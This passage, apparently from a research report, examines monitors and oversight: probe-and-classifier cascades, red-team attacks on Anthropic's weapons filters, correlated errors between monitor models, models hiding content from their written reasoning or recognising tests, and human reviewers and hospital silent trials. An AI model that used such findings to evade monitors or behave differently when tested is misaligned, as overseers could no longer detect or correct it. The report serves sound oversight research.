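Since each monitor did better on some types of case, Kramár's team combined them in a cascade with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- if the probe's score is τ₁ or lower, there is no alarm
- if it lies between τ₁ and τ₂, the language model decides
- if it is τ₂ or higher, the probe raises the alarm alone

A very high probe score is enough to flag a case here, unlike in a cascade where both monitors have to flag it. An attack that the probe scores at or below τ₁ still never reaches the language model. Lowering τ₁ and raising τ₂ sends more cases to the language model and costs more.

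Using the probe for most prompts and sending about 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either alone. Past a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash raised the error. The probe was apparently better than Flash on the cases where the probe was most confident, so a developer who sent every prompt to Flash would pay more and get a higher error than one who sent only 8%.

The study also reports a cascade with a lower error than Flash at about one-fiftieth of the cost. It may use different thresholds, because if all prompts were equally long, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about one-twelfth as much as sending them all.

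The cost saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy, because the error bars are wide and overlap for most of the settings. The team also counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as serious an error as a miss. A developer who worried more about misses would choose other thresholds and might find a smaller benefit. The results were good enough to inform Google's decision to deploy probes on Gemini to guard against cyberattacks.

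### Four versions of Anthropic's filter

Anthropic tested successive versions of its weapons filter by paying people to attack them. The attackers looked for a single method that would work on eight target questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unfiltered model's answer.

The first version used two classifiers, one for the user's prompt and one for the model's answer. The second used an exchange classifier, which read the answer together with the prompt while the model was still writing. The third added a smaller classifier that screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. In the fourth, a probe screened the traffic and passed on about 5.5%.

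| Version | Vulnerabilities found | Queries by attackers | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Relative computing cost | Live traffic refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

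The fourth version uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. Most of the saving between the third and fourth versions comes from the screening step. In the third version, the small classifier screened every exchange, using about a third as much compute per exchange as the large one, and passed a tenth of the traffic to the large classifier. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the third version averages 0.33 for screening plus 0.10 for the large classifier, or 0.43. In the fourth version, the probe screens with almost no extra compute, so the average is about 0.055 for the traffic it passes on, roughly an eighth of the third version's total.

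The fall in vulnerabilities is less certain, because the last figure is based on a single discovery. If the fourth version had been as weak as the first, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between tests, and the versions protected different Claude models. Nobody in the paid programme found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions from either of the last two versions. Experts outside the programme found such methods for the third version, with a lot of effort.

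The fourth version's false-alarm rate was 0.05% in the silent run, which lasted from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, compared with 0.38% for the earlier system. Most of that improvement came before the probe, because the first version in the table already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The second and third versions interrupted slightly fewer users than the fourth. A developer who moved from the third version to the fourth would therefore get a much lower cost, and perhaps better security, but a few more false alarms.

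Anthropic also ran a fairer comparison, testing the monitors on the same roughly 7,000 conversations from earlier attacks. With each monitor set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe let through fewer successful attacks than the smaller classifier and almost as few as the larger one. But the team cut the conversations off at 20,000 tokens, so this test would not have exposed the problem Google found with much longer inputs.

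### Whether two monitors miss the same cases

In Anthropic's fourth version, the probe's score still counts after the probe passes an exchange to the classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. This helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the filter flags any final score above zero. If the classifier wrongly gives a dangerous exchange −1 but the probe gives it +2, the final score is 0.65 and the filter flags it. If the probe also gives it −1, the final score is −1 for any weights that sum to 1, and the filter misses it.

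Cunningham's team compared how pairs of monitors ranked the same attacks by suspiciousness. The rankings from the probe and the larger classifier were less alike than those from the two classifiers, although all three monitors were trained on similar examples. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less computation. The rankings include attacks that every monitor caught, so they are only indirect evidence about whether the monitors miss the same attacks.

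*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. When asked whether claims were true, both models in a pair accepted 13% of the false ones. When probes on the same models judged the claims instead, this fell to 9%, but only because each probe was right more often. The probes' errors were slightly more correlated than those in the models' answers (0.28 versus 0.25).

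These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because each pair here consisted of two probes, while Anthropic paired a probe with a classifier that reads text. They suggest that a probe isn't automatically independent of other monitors, and that Anthropic's gain may come from combining two different methods.

Choosing a second monitor from another family of models also helped little. With one type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared errors rose slightly. A developer picking a second monitor should therefore consider its error rate before its model family.

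The same paper describes a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The tester asks each model about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two models that both do this share an error. On some datasets, up to 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, and the check could prove at most 11%. The check can't detect errors that a model makes consistently, but it could be an easy addition to a silent run, where reviewers see few of the cases that both monitors pass.

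Better models seem to share more of their mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from a standard measure that removes the agreement expected by chance:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they do so on 91%, the measure is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The team's version also takes into account whether two wrong models gave the same wrong answer. Among 130 models, the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers.

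Goel and colleagues tested nine models as judges, and all nine favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, one judge from the Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model as correct on 71% of questions and a Llama model on 67%. On a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, the Llama model had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

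*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture. Monitors are often built from the developer's own internal models, as monika_j and Hobbhahn point out. A capable monitor could therefore share the faults of the model it watches.

Adding a third or fourth model may not solve this. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on people found 0.1 to 0.3. If the three models' errors are equally large, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by about 15%, rather than the 67% that independent errors would allow. Forecasting differs from spotting dangerous requests, and one of the models was GPT-4o, which is now old. But *Decomposing and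 Detecting Shared Error Across Models* cites a 2026 study in which nine leading models acting as judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

### When the reasoning stops being readable

Some monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), a report for AISI that draws on interviews with 25 experts, calls this reasoning the most informative signal currently available for monitoring. The reasoning can reveal, for example, that a model is exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task.

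Monitoring a model's reasoning works only if the model writes that reasoning down, and future models may not. Taylor's report describes more than twenty ways in which current oversight could get worse. For example, models may do more of their reasoning internally, or store memories as numbers instead of text. AISI's experts disagreed about whether designs that reason entirely internally will become dominant. AISI also found that existing oversight methods largely work well on today's systems.

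By December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". One sign was GPT-6 Astra's ability to solve long mathematics problems without written working. Another, described by 凤凰网, was that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when AISI researchers explicitly told them to. They still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, and AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

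The loss would matter most when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that monitoring can fail in this situation. A model's actions reveal that it has deleted a company's backups, but deliberately poor research may look like an honest mistake. Taylor therefore treats monitoring actions alone as a minimum, adequate for tasks where a harmful action is obvious.

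A developer could have to replace a monitor before a better one exists, because the old one no longer receives useful text. Probes are the obvious candidates, and simple ones already work in some products. But according to Taylor's report, methods for reading a model's internals are not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. The replacement could therefore catch a smaller share of bad cases than the old monitor did, even if it was the best option left.

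This is a reason to develop the replacement early. While the reasoning is still informative, it can help reviewers label bad cases, and they can use those labels to train and test a probe that reads only activations. A developer that waits until the reasoning is uninformative will have fewer labelled cases to check the new monitor. It may also fail to notice the decline unless it keeps testing the old monitor on each new model. A fixed rule about actions, such as an alarm whenever an agent tries to change its own permissions, would keep working even after the reasoning became uninformative, because it doesn't use the reasoning.

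### Tests that the model recognises

According to AISI, leading models are getting better at telling when they are in a test, and they can then behave differently. Taylor's report warns that this already threatens the validity of some checks for dangerous tendencies. This ability also weakens tests of monitors, because a test can measure what a monitor catches only if the monitored model misbehaves.

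Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tasks when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. In 1,000 test tasks, it would misbehave about 20 times if it never suspected a test. If a monitor caught all 20 cases, its miss rate would be below about 14%, with 95% confidence. If the model suspected a test in 90% of the tasks, it would misbehave only about twice, and catching both cases would show only that the miss rate was below 78%. The developer might also conclude that the model misbehaves a tenth as often as it does when it does not suspect a test.

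A language-model monitor might recognise a test and judge staged cases more carefully than live ones. Test results for a written rule are somewhat easier to trust because a rule can't do this, but they could still mislead the developer if the rule fits the staged cases better than the real ones.

Developers can get more bad cases by fabricating records of an agent causing harm, but the test results then depend on how they fabricate them. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. If a developer tested its old monitor on the hardest set and its new one on the easiest, the new one would appear to miss about a hundredth as many attacks even if the two were identical. The developer should test both monitors on the same attacks, generated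 in several ways, and look at the worst result for each as well as the average.

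## Experiments on whether people catch more errors with transparent tools

Laboratory tests of monitors leave out the people who have to decide whether to believe the result. But much of the case for keeping a transparent monitor depends on the hope that nurses, loan officers and safety reviewers who can see how a score was produced will notice when it is wrong.

People could use a transparent tool to catch errors in two ways. A user can question the score for a single case, usually with other work waiting, or a specialist can read the whole rule, with no case pending, and look for inputs it would get wrong. Nearly all the experiments test the first kind of audit, and their results are mostly discouraging. The evidence for the second kind is more encouraging but largely anecdotal.

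Someone checking a monitor can over-rely on it by accepting wrong output, or under-rely on it by rejecting correct output. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test has to measure both mistakes, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

### Apartment prices with a visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 paid online participants estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. In the first, which had 1,250 participants, some got a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others got one that used eight. Half of each group saw the model's formula and half saw only the price it produced. Another group had no model. The two models gave the same rounded price for all but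 one of the test apartments, so the groups with a model differed almost only in what they could see.

The two-feature formula was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The formula worked fairly well on ordinary apartments. To see whether people would correct a large mistake, the researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment of 726 square feet with three bathrooms. The formula valued it at $1,516,000, which is $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. Anyone looking at the formula could have seen that the two additional bathrooms added the $700,000.

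People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations. But on ordinary apartments they followed its advice no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model did, although following it would have improved their estimates. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see a formula corrected the model's price by about $37,000 less, on average, than people who couldn't.

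That effect is small, 0.19 standard deviations, but it grew to 0.34 when the team repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high. Both effect sizes follow from the team's published test statistics. If people's answers follow bell curves, a gap of 0.34 means a random person without the formula corrects the price more than a random person with it about 60% of the time. The effect did not appear reliably for a milder oddity, a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms.

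The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. Two further experiments support this. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw any model, and the difference between visible and hidden formulas disappeared. In the fourth, half of the 800 participants saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the formula again corrected less, by about 0.36 standard deviations. With it, both groups corrected more and no longer differed significantly.

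A two-feature formula is about as readable as a model can be, so complexity doesn't explain the failure. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst at predicting the model's output and made the least accurate price estimates. The hospital early warning score has seven lines, so it is closer to the eight-feature formula, though its points are much easier to add up.

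The participants were members of the public paid a flat fee of $1 to $2.50, so they had little reason to be careful. A nurse who uses the same chart every day might do better.

### Clinicians shown a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Six of the nine cases came with an AI prediction, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

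According to The Hospitalist, 231 of the clinicians saw only the model's predictions, and the other 226 also saw explanations. The explanations were heatmaps, which colour the parts of a chest X-ray that influenced the model most.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and its heatmaps did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy, even though they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

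Suppose a hospital's model makes standard predictions for most patients and biased ones for a share q. Without explanations, the model does more good than harm if 2.9 × (1 − q) is greater than 11.3 × q, so q must be below about 20%. A hospital might tolerate a larger share if it expected its staff to spot the biased predictions, but these results don't support doing so.

The experiment is stronger evidence against explaining opaque monitors than against using scorecards. To find the fault, a clinician had to recognise that the model was relying on bone density, connect this with age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. A scorecard shows such things directly. One of the Korean triage scores described earlier adds 20 points for an age of 80 or more, and a doctor can disagree with that without interpreting a picture. Still, the apartment experiments suggest that people may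 see a plain number and not question it.

In its guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration asks developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review its reasoning.

### Reading an AI model's reasoning

Written reasoning is easier to follow than a heatmap. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 online workers a picture and a short scenario, along with an AI model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable and the reasoning for it. Some of the reasoning was sound, but in the rest the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

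| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Treated as yes-or-no monitors, the readers had an AUROC of 0.77 for contradictions but only 0.62 for missing steps. Readers who overlooked an error agreed with the verdict almost as much as readers of sound reasoning did. Confident wording also reduced the share of people who reported errors, from 47.0% with neutral wording to 40.5%.

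The weakness with missing steps is serious for anyone who reviews an AI agent's plans, since a model with something to hide would probably leave it out. Missing steps were also the most common fault the team found in six real models' explanations. The team acknowledges that some of the steps omitted in the experiment may have seemed too obvious to state. On the other hand, the workers were asked directly whether the reasoning contained an error, a question that a reviewer with a queue of alarms may never consider.

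### Giving overseers AI help

Organisations can also give an overseer an AI assistant that finds evidence, explains its answer or criticises someone else's. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in 2021, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Later teams have tried to design assistants that avoid this, but their results conflict.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had online workers check facts in AI-written sentences. They assigned about 72 people to each of ten conditions, one without help and nine with different kinds of help. On the sentences the AI was least confident about, workers without help were right 69.3% of the time. Those shown search results and quoted evidence were right 73.3% of the time, and no other kind of help improved accuracy significantly.

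In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used harder and more varied questions. They showed people the two most likely answers from the model GPT-5-mini, each with a short explanation. On the questions where the model was least confident, accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%.

Both teams separated the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong:

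| Help given | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence only (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 points | +2.5 points, not significant |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict (Jain and colleagues) | about +15 points | Significantly worse |
| Two likeliest answers, explained (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 points | +5.3 points, not significant |

None of these kinds of help made people significantly better at catching the AI's mistakes. The gains came from people accepting more of its correct answers, and an organisation could also get those gains by following the AI without a reviewer. Showing people evidence without a verdict at least did no harm when the AI was wrong.

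The two teams got different results when they combined people with AI. Jain and colleagues let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the rest to people who had the evidence. Together they were right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. When Xu and colleagues divided the work by confidence, the gain was only 0.4 points. In their tests, the AI's confidence predicted its mistakes poorly, and no better than chance on questions about deception. A cascade that sends only uncertain cases to a human reviewer would have the same weakness.

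Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) got a worse result in *Confirmation bias*. Their 192 participants questioned a language model about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. They knew the model was usually right. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting every answer the model gave when asked directly. Half of them had first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers, which made no significant difference overall but did make them more accurate when the model was wrong.

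Showing people two answers helped in Recchia's study when the AI was wrong, but in Xu's mainly when it was right. The comparison groups may explain part of this difference. Recchia's control group could also talk to the AI and already benefited from its correct answers, while Xu's control group had no AI. Recchia's questions also had only two possible answers, so one of the arguments always supported the right one, whereas GPT-5-mini's two suggestions in Xu's study could both be wrong.

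*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports the most optimistic result. Its participants were worse than an AI model at solving mathematics problems from China's university entrance exam, but better at judging solutions. The model's answers were right 46.1% of the time, while people who critiqued those answers were right 53.1% of the time and people who judged critiques were right 56.3% of the time. Mathematics may be unusually easy to oversee because people can check a solution line by line, which few members of the public can do with a claim about contract law. The AI was also a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a stronger one might make fewer mistakes that people can find.

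The overseer's prior knowledge seems to matter more than the format of the help. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination beat both when the people had been better than the AI to begin with. Teachers and nurses may know things about a pupil or patient that are not in any model's input, but expertise does not guarantee success. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, people with AI explanations mostly remained below the 80% accuracy of the AI alone.

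Practice changes the results too. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of workers, accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Showing evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. A display that helps new staff in testing could therefore make experienced staff less accurate a year later.

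Giving every reviewer the same explanation could also make their mistakes more alike. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are far too few to establish an effect. But if the effect is real, a second reviewer who reads the same explanation as the first will catch fewer of the errors the first one missed than a reviewer who does not.

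### Reading the whole rule at leisure

The participants in all these experiments judged one case at a time, and none had the job of reading a whole rule and listing the cases it would get wrong. The experiments may also overstate how well people catch errors in practice, because Recchia's participants spent about seven minutes on each question, and few nurses have that long to question a score.

Seeing the model's formula did not help users judge a single apartment, but it did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues find the model's main weakness. They needed apartments that the model would price badly for their experiments, and they found them by reading the formula, which adds $350,000 for every bathroom however small the apartment is. They say that this would have been harder with an opaque model.

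Doctors and engineers have found faults in the same way, including the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model by Deasy and colleagues that predicted deaths in intensive care from many recorded variables. A closer look showed that one of its strong predictors was a visit from a priest. Such a model can be accurate on past records because priests visit the dying, but its predictions could go wrong if visiting habits changed.

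Specialists can examine opaque models too. DeGrave and colleagues used heatmaps, among other methods, to study models that diagnose COVID-19 from X-rays. Even if a heatmap doesn't help a doctor with one patient, an engineer who compares many heatmaps may notice that they keep highlighting areas outside the lungs. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a single case study, with no comparison group, in which a user with a visual tool worked through 97 steps of an AI model's reasoning and traced its wrong results to an early subtraction mistake.

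People who have time may not use it this way. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports on workshops in which experts had to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests. Most started by grading the tests themselves and comparing marks. Some then proposed concentrating on cases where they expected the system to be weak, such as unusual answers and tests with zero or full marks. An organisation that wants an audit of the rule should assign it as a separate task.

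These stories don't show how often such audits succeed, because people rarely write about an audit that missed a fault. To measure the success rate, researchers could plant a known fault in a scorecard and in an opaque model, give each specialist one of the two for a day, and count how many find the fault and how many report faults that aren't there. If 60% found it in the scorecard and 30% in the opaque model, a study with about 40 specialists in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

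### What a readable rule is worth

On current evidence, a readable rule is probably most useful to someone with the time to study it and the authority to change it. Suppose one faulty line causes 5 of the old monitor's 20 misses per 10,000 cases, and an audit has a 50% chance of finding it. If each miss costs £10,000, the audit saves an average of £25,000 per 10,000 cases from then on. Staff who check individual alarms could not make this saving, because they never see the missed cases.

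Even after a successful repair, the old monitor would have 15 misses, compared with 10 for the opaque monitor in the same example. Readability alone would seldom justify rejecting a much more accurate monitor. It is a better reason to keep the old monitor alongside the new one and audit it regularly.

Staff who use a monitor case by case probably gain little from seeing its formula, and may do better if the details stay hidden until they ask for them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. Having people record their own judgement first is better supported by evidence. The early warning score already allows a nurse's concern to override a low total, so a hospital could ask nurses to record any concern before they add up the points. This would also give staff regular practice at judging patients unaided, a skill they might otherwise lose. Because it takes time on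 every case, it is practical on a ward but impossible for a filter that handles millions of conversations.

A warning about unusual cases takes less of the user's time and worked well in the fourth apartment experiment. But the researchers wrote that warning by hand, for apartments they had designed to make the model err. A hospital or bank would need software to recognise unusual cases, and that software would in effect be another monitor, with its own misses and false alarms.

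## Silent runs and live trials in hospitals

Experiments with staged cases show how people might respond to a monitor, but a hospital that wants to replace its early warning score also needs to know how the new monitor performs on its own patients. It can test this first in a silent run, where staff cannot see the scores, and then in a live trial, where they can act on them. Silent runs have revealed serious technical faults that past records could not. There is much less evidence that new monitors improve patient outcomes, and most of it comes from non-randomised studies.

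In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) call the lack of local evidence on performance, fairness and safety a major gap and discuss silent trials as a way to fill it. Co-author Alex John London is the philosopher who argued for judging medical AI by proven performance instead of explanations.

### How hospitals keep the scores hidden

Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a model silently on 1,052 admissions of children with heart conditions between January and June 2024. As *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes, the model predicted each child's length of stay on admission and stored the prediction where clinicians could not see it. The team later compared the predictions with the actual stays, month by month. Monthly results make it easier to notice a model getting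 worse, which a single figure for the whole period could hide.

Hiding the scores from doctors protects patients from an untested monitor. It also protects the test, because a doctor might operate in response to a high score, and the operation would then count as evidence that the score was right.

An NHS project used the same approach, which it called "shadow mode", for software that looks for signs of lung cancer in chest X-rays. According to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, neither radiologists nor other clinicians saw the software's output. The team used the results to choose the software's settings and prepare a safety case.

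There is no standard way to run silent or live trials of medical AI. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found only 18 studies of how medical AI performs or is managed after development, and few of those monitored a system in live use. It cites another 2026 review, by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found that researchers vary widely in what they call silent trials and what they report about them, and that no formal guidance exists. A hospital that reads "validated in a silent trial" in a supplier's brochure should therefore ask who could see the scores, how long the run lasted and how many bad cases it included.

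### A model that flagged every kidney

The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto built a model to read ultrasound images of babies with swollen kidneys. The swelling usually goes away without treatment, but sometimes it comes from an obstruction that needs surgery. Finding out which children need surgery can take years of scans and some painful tests, so an early prediction would be useful.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) ran the model on new patients from August to December 2020. A research team recorded the model's predictions while clinicians treated the children as usual, without seeing the predictions. The table covers the version of the model that used only the images.

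| Test | AUROC | Obstructed kidneys caught | Other kidneys flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the original records | 0.90 | 92% | 31% |
| First silent run | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| First silent run, image format corrected | 0.84 | 99% | 74% |
| Second silent run, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 48% |

In the first silent run, the model flagged every kidney. The team noticed that the new patients were younger than the old ones, that more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, and that the images looked different. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney barely helped, raising AUROC to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and converting the new images to JPEGs before the model read them restored most of its accuracy.

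A test on past records would probably never have revealed this fault, however many records it used. The team had set aside a random fifth of its records for testing, but those images had gone through the same processing as the rest. The silent run exposed the fault without the children's outcomes, because a monitor that flags everybody is obviously broken. A partial failure would have been harder to notice.

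The team was right to carry out a second silent run. It had used the first to find the fault and choose the repair, so good results on the same images could not show that the repair would work on new ones. Even the second run's miss rate is less certain than it looks in the table, because the 75 observations of obstructed kidneys came from only 28 children.

The repaired model also raised about 305 false alarms for 74 correct ones, flagging 48% of the 636 kidneys that did not need surgery. Only about one alarm in five was justified, although an AUROC of 0.92 would look like a complete recovery. The clinicians had asked for a threshold that would catch at least 90% of obstructions. The threshold used caught nearly all of them, which meant more false alarms.

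### Live data and tidied records

Hospital records also change after staff first enter them. Suppose a nurse types a pulse of 27 instead of 72 and corrects it ten minutes later. A live monitor would score the wrong number, while a test on past records might use only the corrected one.

A new version of eCART, the boosted early warning score that did best in the Yale comparison, performed slightly worse on live data than on past records. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) tested this version, which uses 97 inputs, including trends, on 205,946 admissions to 21 US hospitals in 2023 and 2024, calculating scores as data arrived. The new version's AUROC for death on a ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours was 0.828, compared with 0.834 on past records.

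For 162,335 of the live admissions, the team also calculated the scores afterwards from stored data. The live system produced 12% more scores, and they averaged 53 out of 100 instead of 49. AUROC was 0.817 live and 0.825 afterwards. Churpek and colleagues suggest that corrected entries and backdated measurements may explain the difference. The 0.008 loss in AUROC hardly matters, but the higher average might. If scores near the alarm threshold also rose, a hospital that had set its threshold on past records would get more alarms than it planned for. A silent run lets the hospital count these alarms before staff have to respond to them.

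In the live period, eCARTv5 beat NEWS, the hand-scored National Early Warning Score, by 0.061. The true gap may be slightly larger, because the team calculated NEWS afterwards and problems with live data did not affect it. An earlier version of eCART, based on logistic regression, scored 0.768, almost the same as NEWS at 0.767, so using a statistical model was not enough by itself to beat hand scoring. As in the Yale comparison, the new version's lead may come as much from its data as from boosting.

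Churpek and Edelson, whose financial interests in eCART affected the Yale comparison, also worked on this study. The paper describes the live test as a silent implementation, but says the software sent its scores back to patients' electronic records. It does not explain who could see them. If staff saw the scores and moved patients to intensive care because of them, the score might have looked more accurate than it was.

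### The old monitor is still saving patients

A silent run hides the new monitor's output but leaves the old monitor working. In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) used data from King's College Hospital in London to show that evaluations of a new model can produce paradoxical results if researchers ignore an existing warning system.

Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate if nobody intervened. The old score flags 60 of them, and staff treat half of those in time, so 70 deteriorate. The new monitor would flag 54 of the old score's 60 patients and 28 of the other 40.

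| | Old score | New monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged, of the 100 in danger | 60 (60%) | 82 (82%) |
| Patients flagged, of the 70 who deteriorated | 30 (43%) | 55 (79%) |

The figures in the bottom row assume that the new monitor flagged the rescued patients as often as it flagged the other patients whom the old score caught. The new monitor's true lead is 22 percentage points, but the silent run would show a lead of 36. Each patient whom the old score helps to save disappears from the list of deteriorations and counts as a false alarm for the old score, so the score looks worse the more patients it helps to save.

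A larger silent run would not remove this bias. The hospital could reduce it by recording treatment as well as outcomes, for example by having doctors who cannot see either score review a sample of flagged patients who recovered. The doctors would have to judge who would have deteriorated without treatment, so the result would be rough, but still better than treating every recovery as a false alarm, particularly if the hospital may retire the old score.

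Silent runs also can't show how people will use the new monitor. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes an AI system for diabetic eye disease that matched specialists on past images but failed in clinics in Thailand. Poor lighting made it reject photographs, and slow internet connections made it time out, which disrupted the nurses' work. A silent run in those clinics could have shown how many photographs the system rejected, but not what nurses do with a waiting patient after a rejection.

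### Advice for triage nurses

The largest live study here tested TriageGO, a system that recommends one of the five triage levels when a patient arrives at an emergency department. R. Andrew Taylor and colleagues published it in NEJM AI in 2025. Three departments in one US health system introduced the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, and the researchers compared the 180 days before each start (83,404 visits in total) with the 180 days after (91,244).

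*AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, a 2026 economic study of the same data by Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, explains how the tool works. It uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and means of arrival to predict whether the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, whether they will need emergency surgery, and whether the hospital will admit them. If the risk of either of the first two outcomes is high enough, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it uses the chance of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with reasons in plain language, and can choose another level.

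| Triage level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (most urgent) | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4–5 (least urgent) | 23.9% | 35.4% |

Nurses put fewer patients in the middle level and many more in the lowest two, whose patients can often use a faster route through the department. The median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers attributed 15.6 minutes of the drop to the tool.

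Nurses also became better at recognising critical illness on arrival, according to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article that quotes the NEJM AI paper. Critically ill patients reached intensive care more than two hours sooner. If the patients before and after were comparable, the nurses caught more emergencies while rating a smaller share of patients as urgent, so misses and false alarms both fell.

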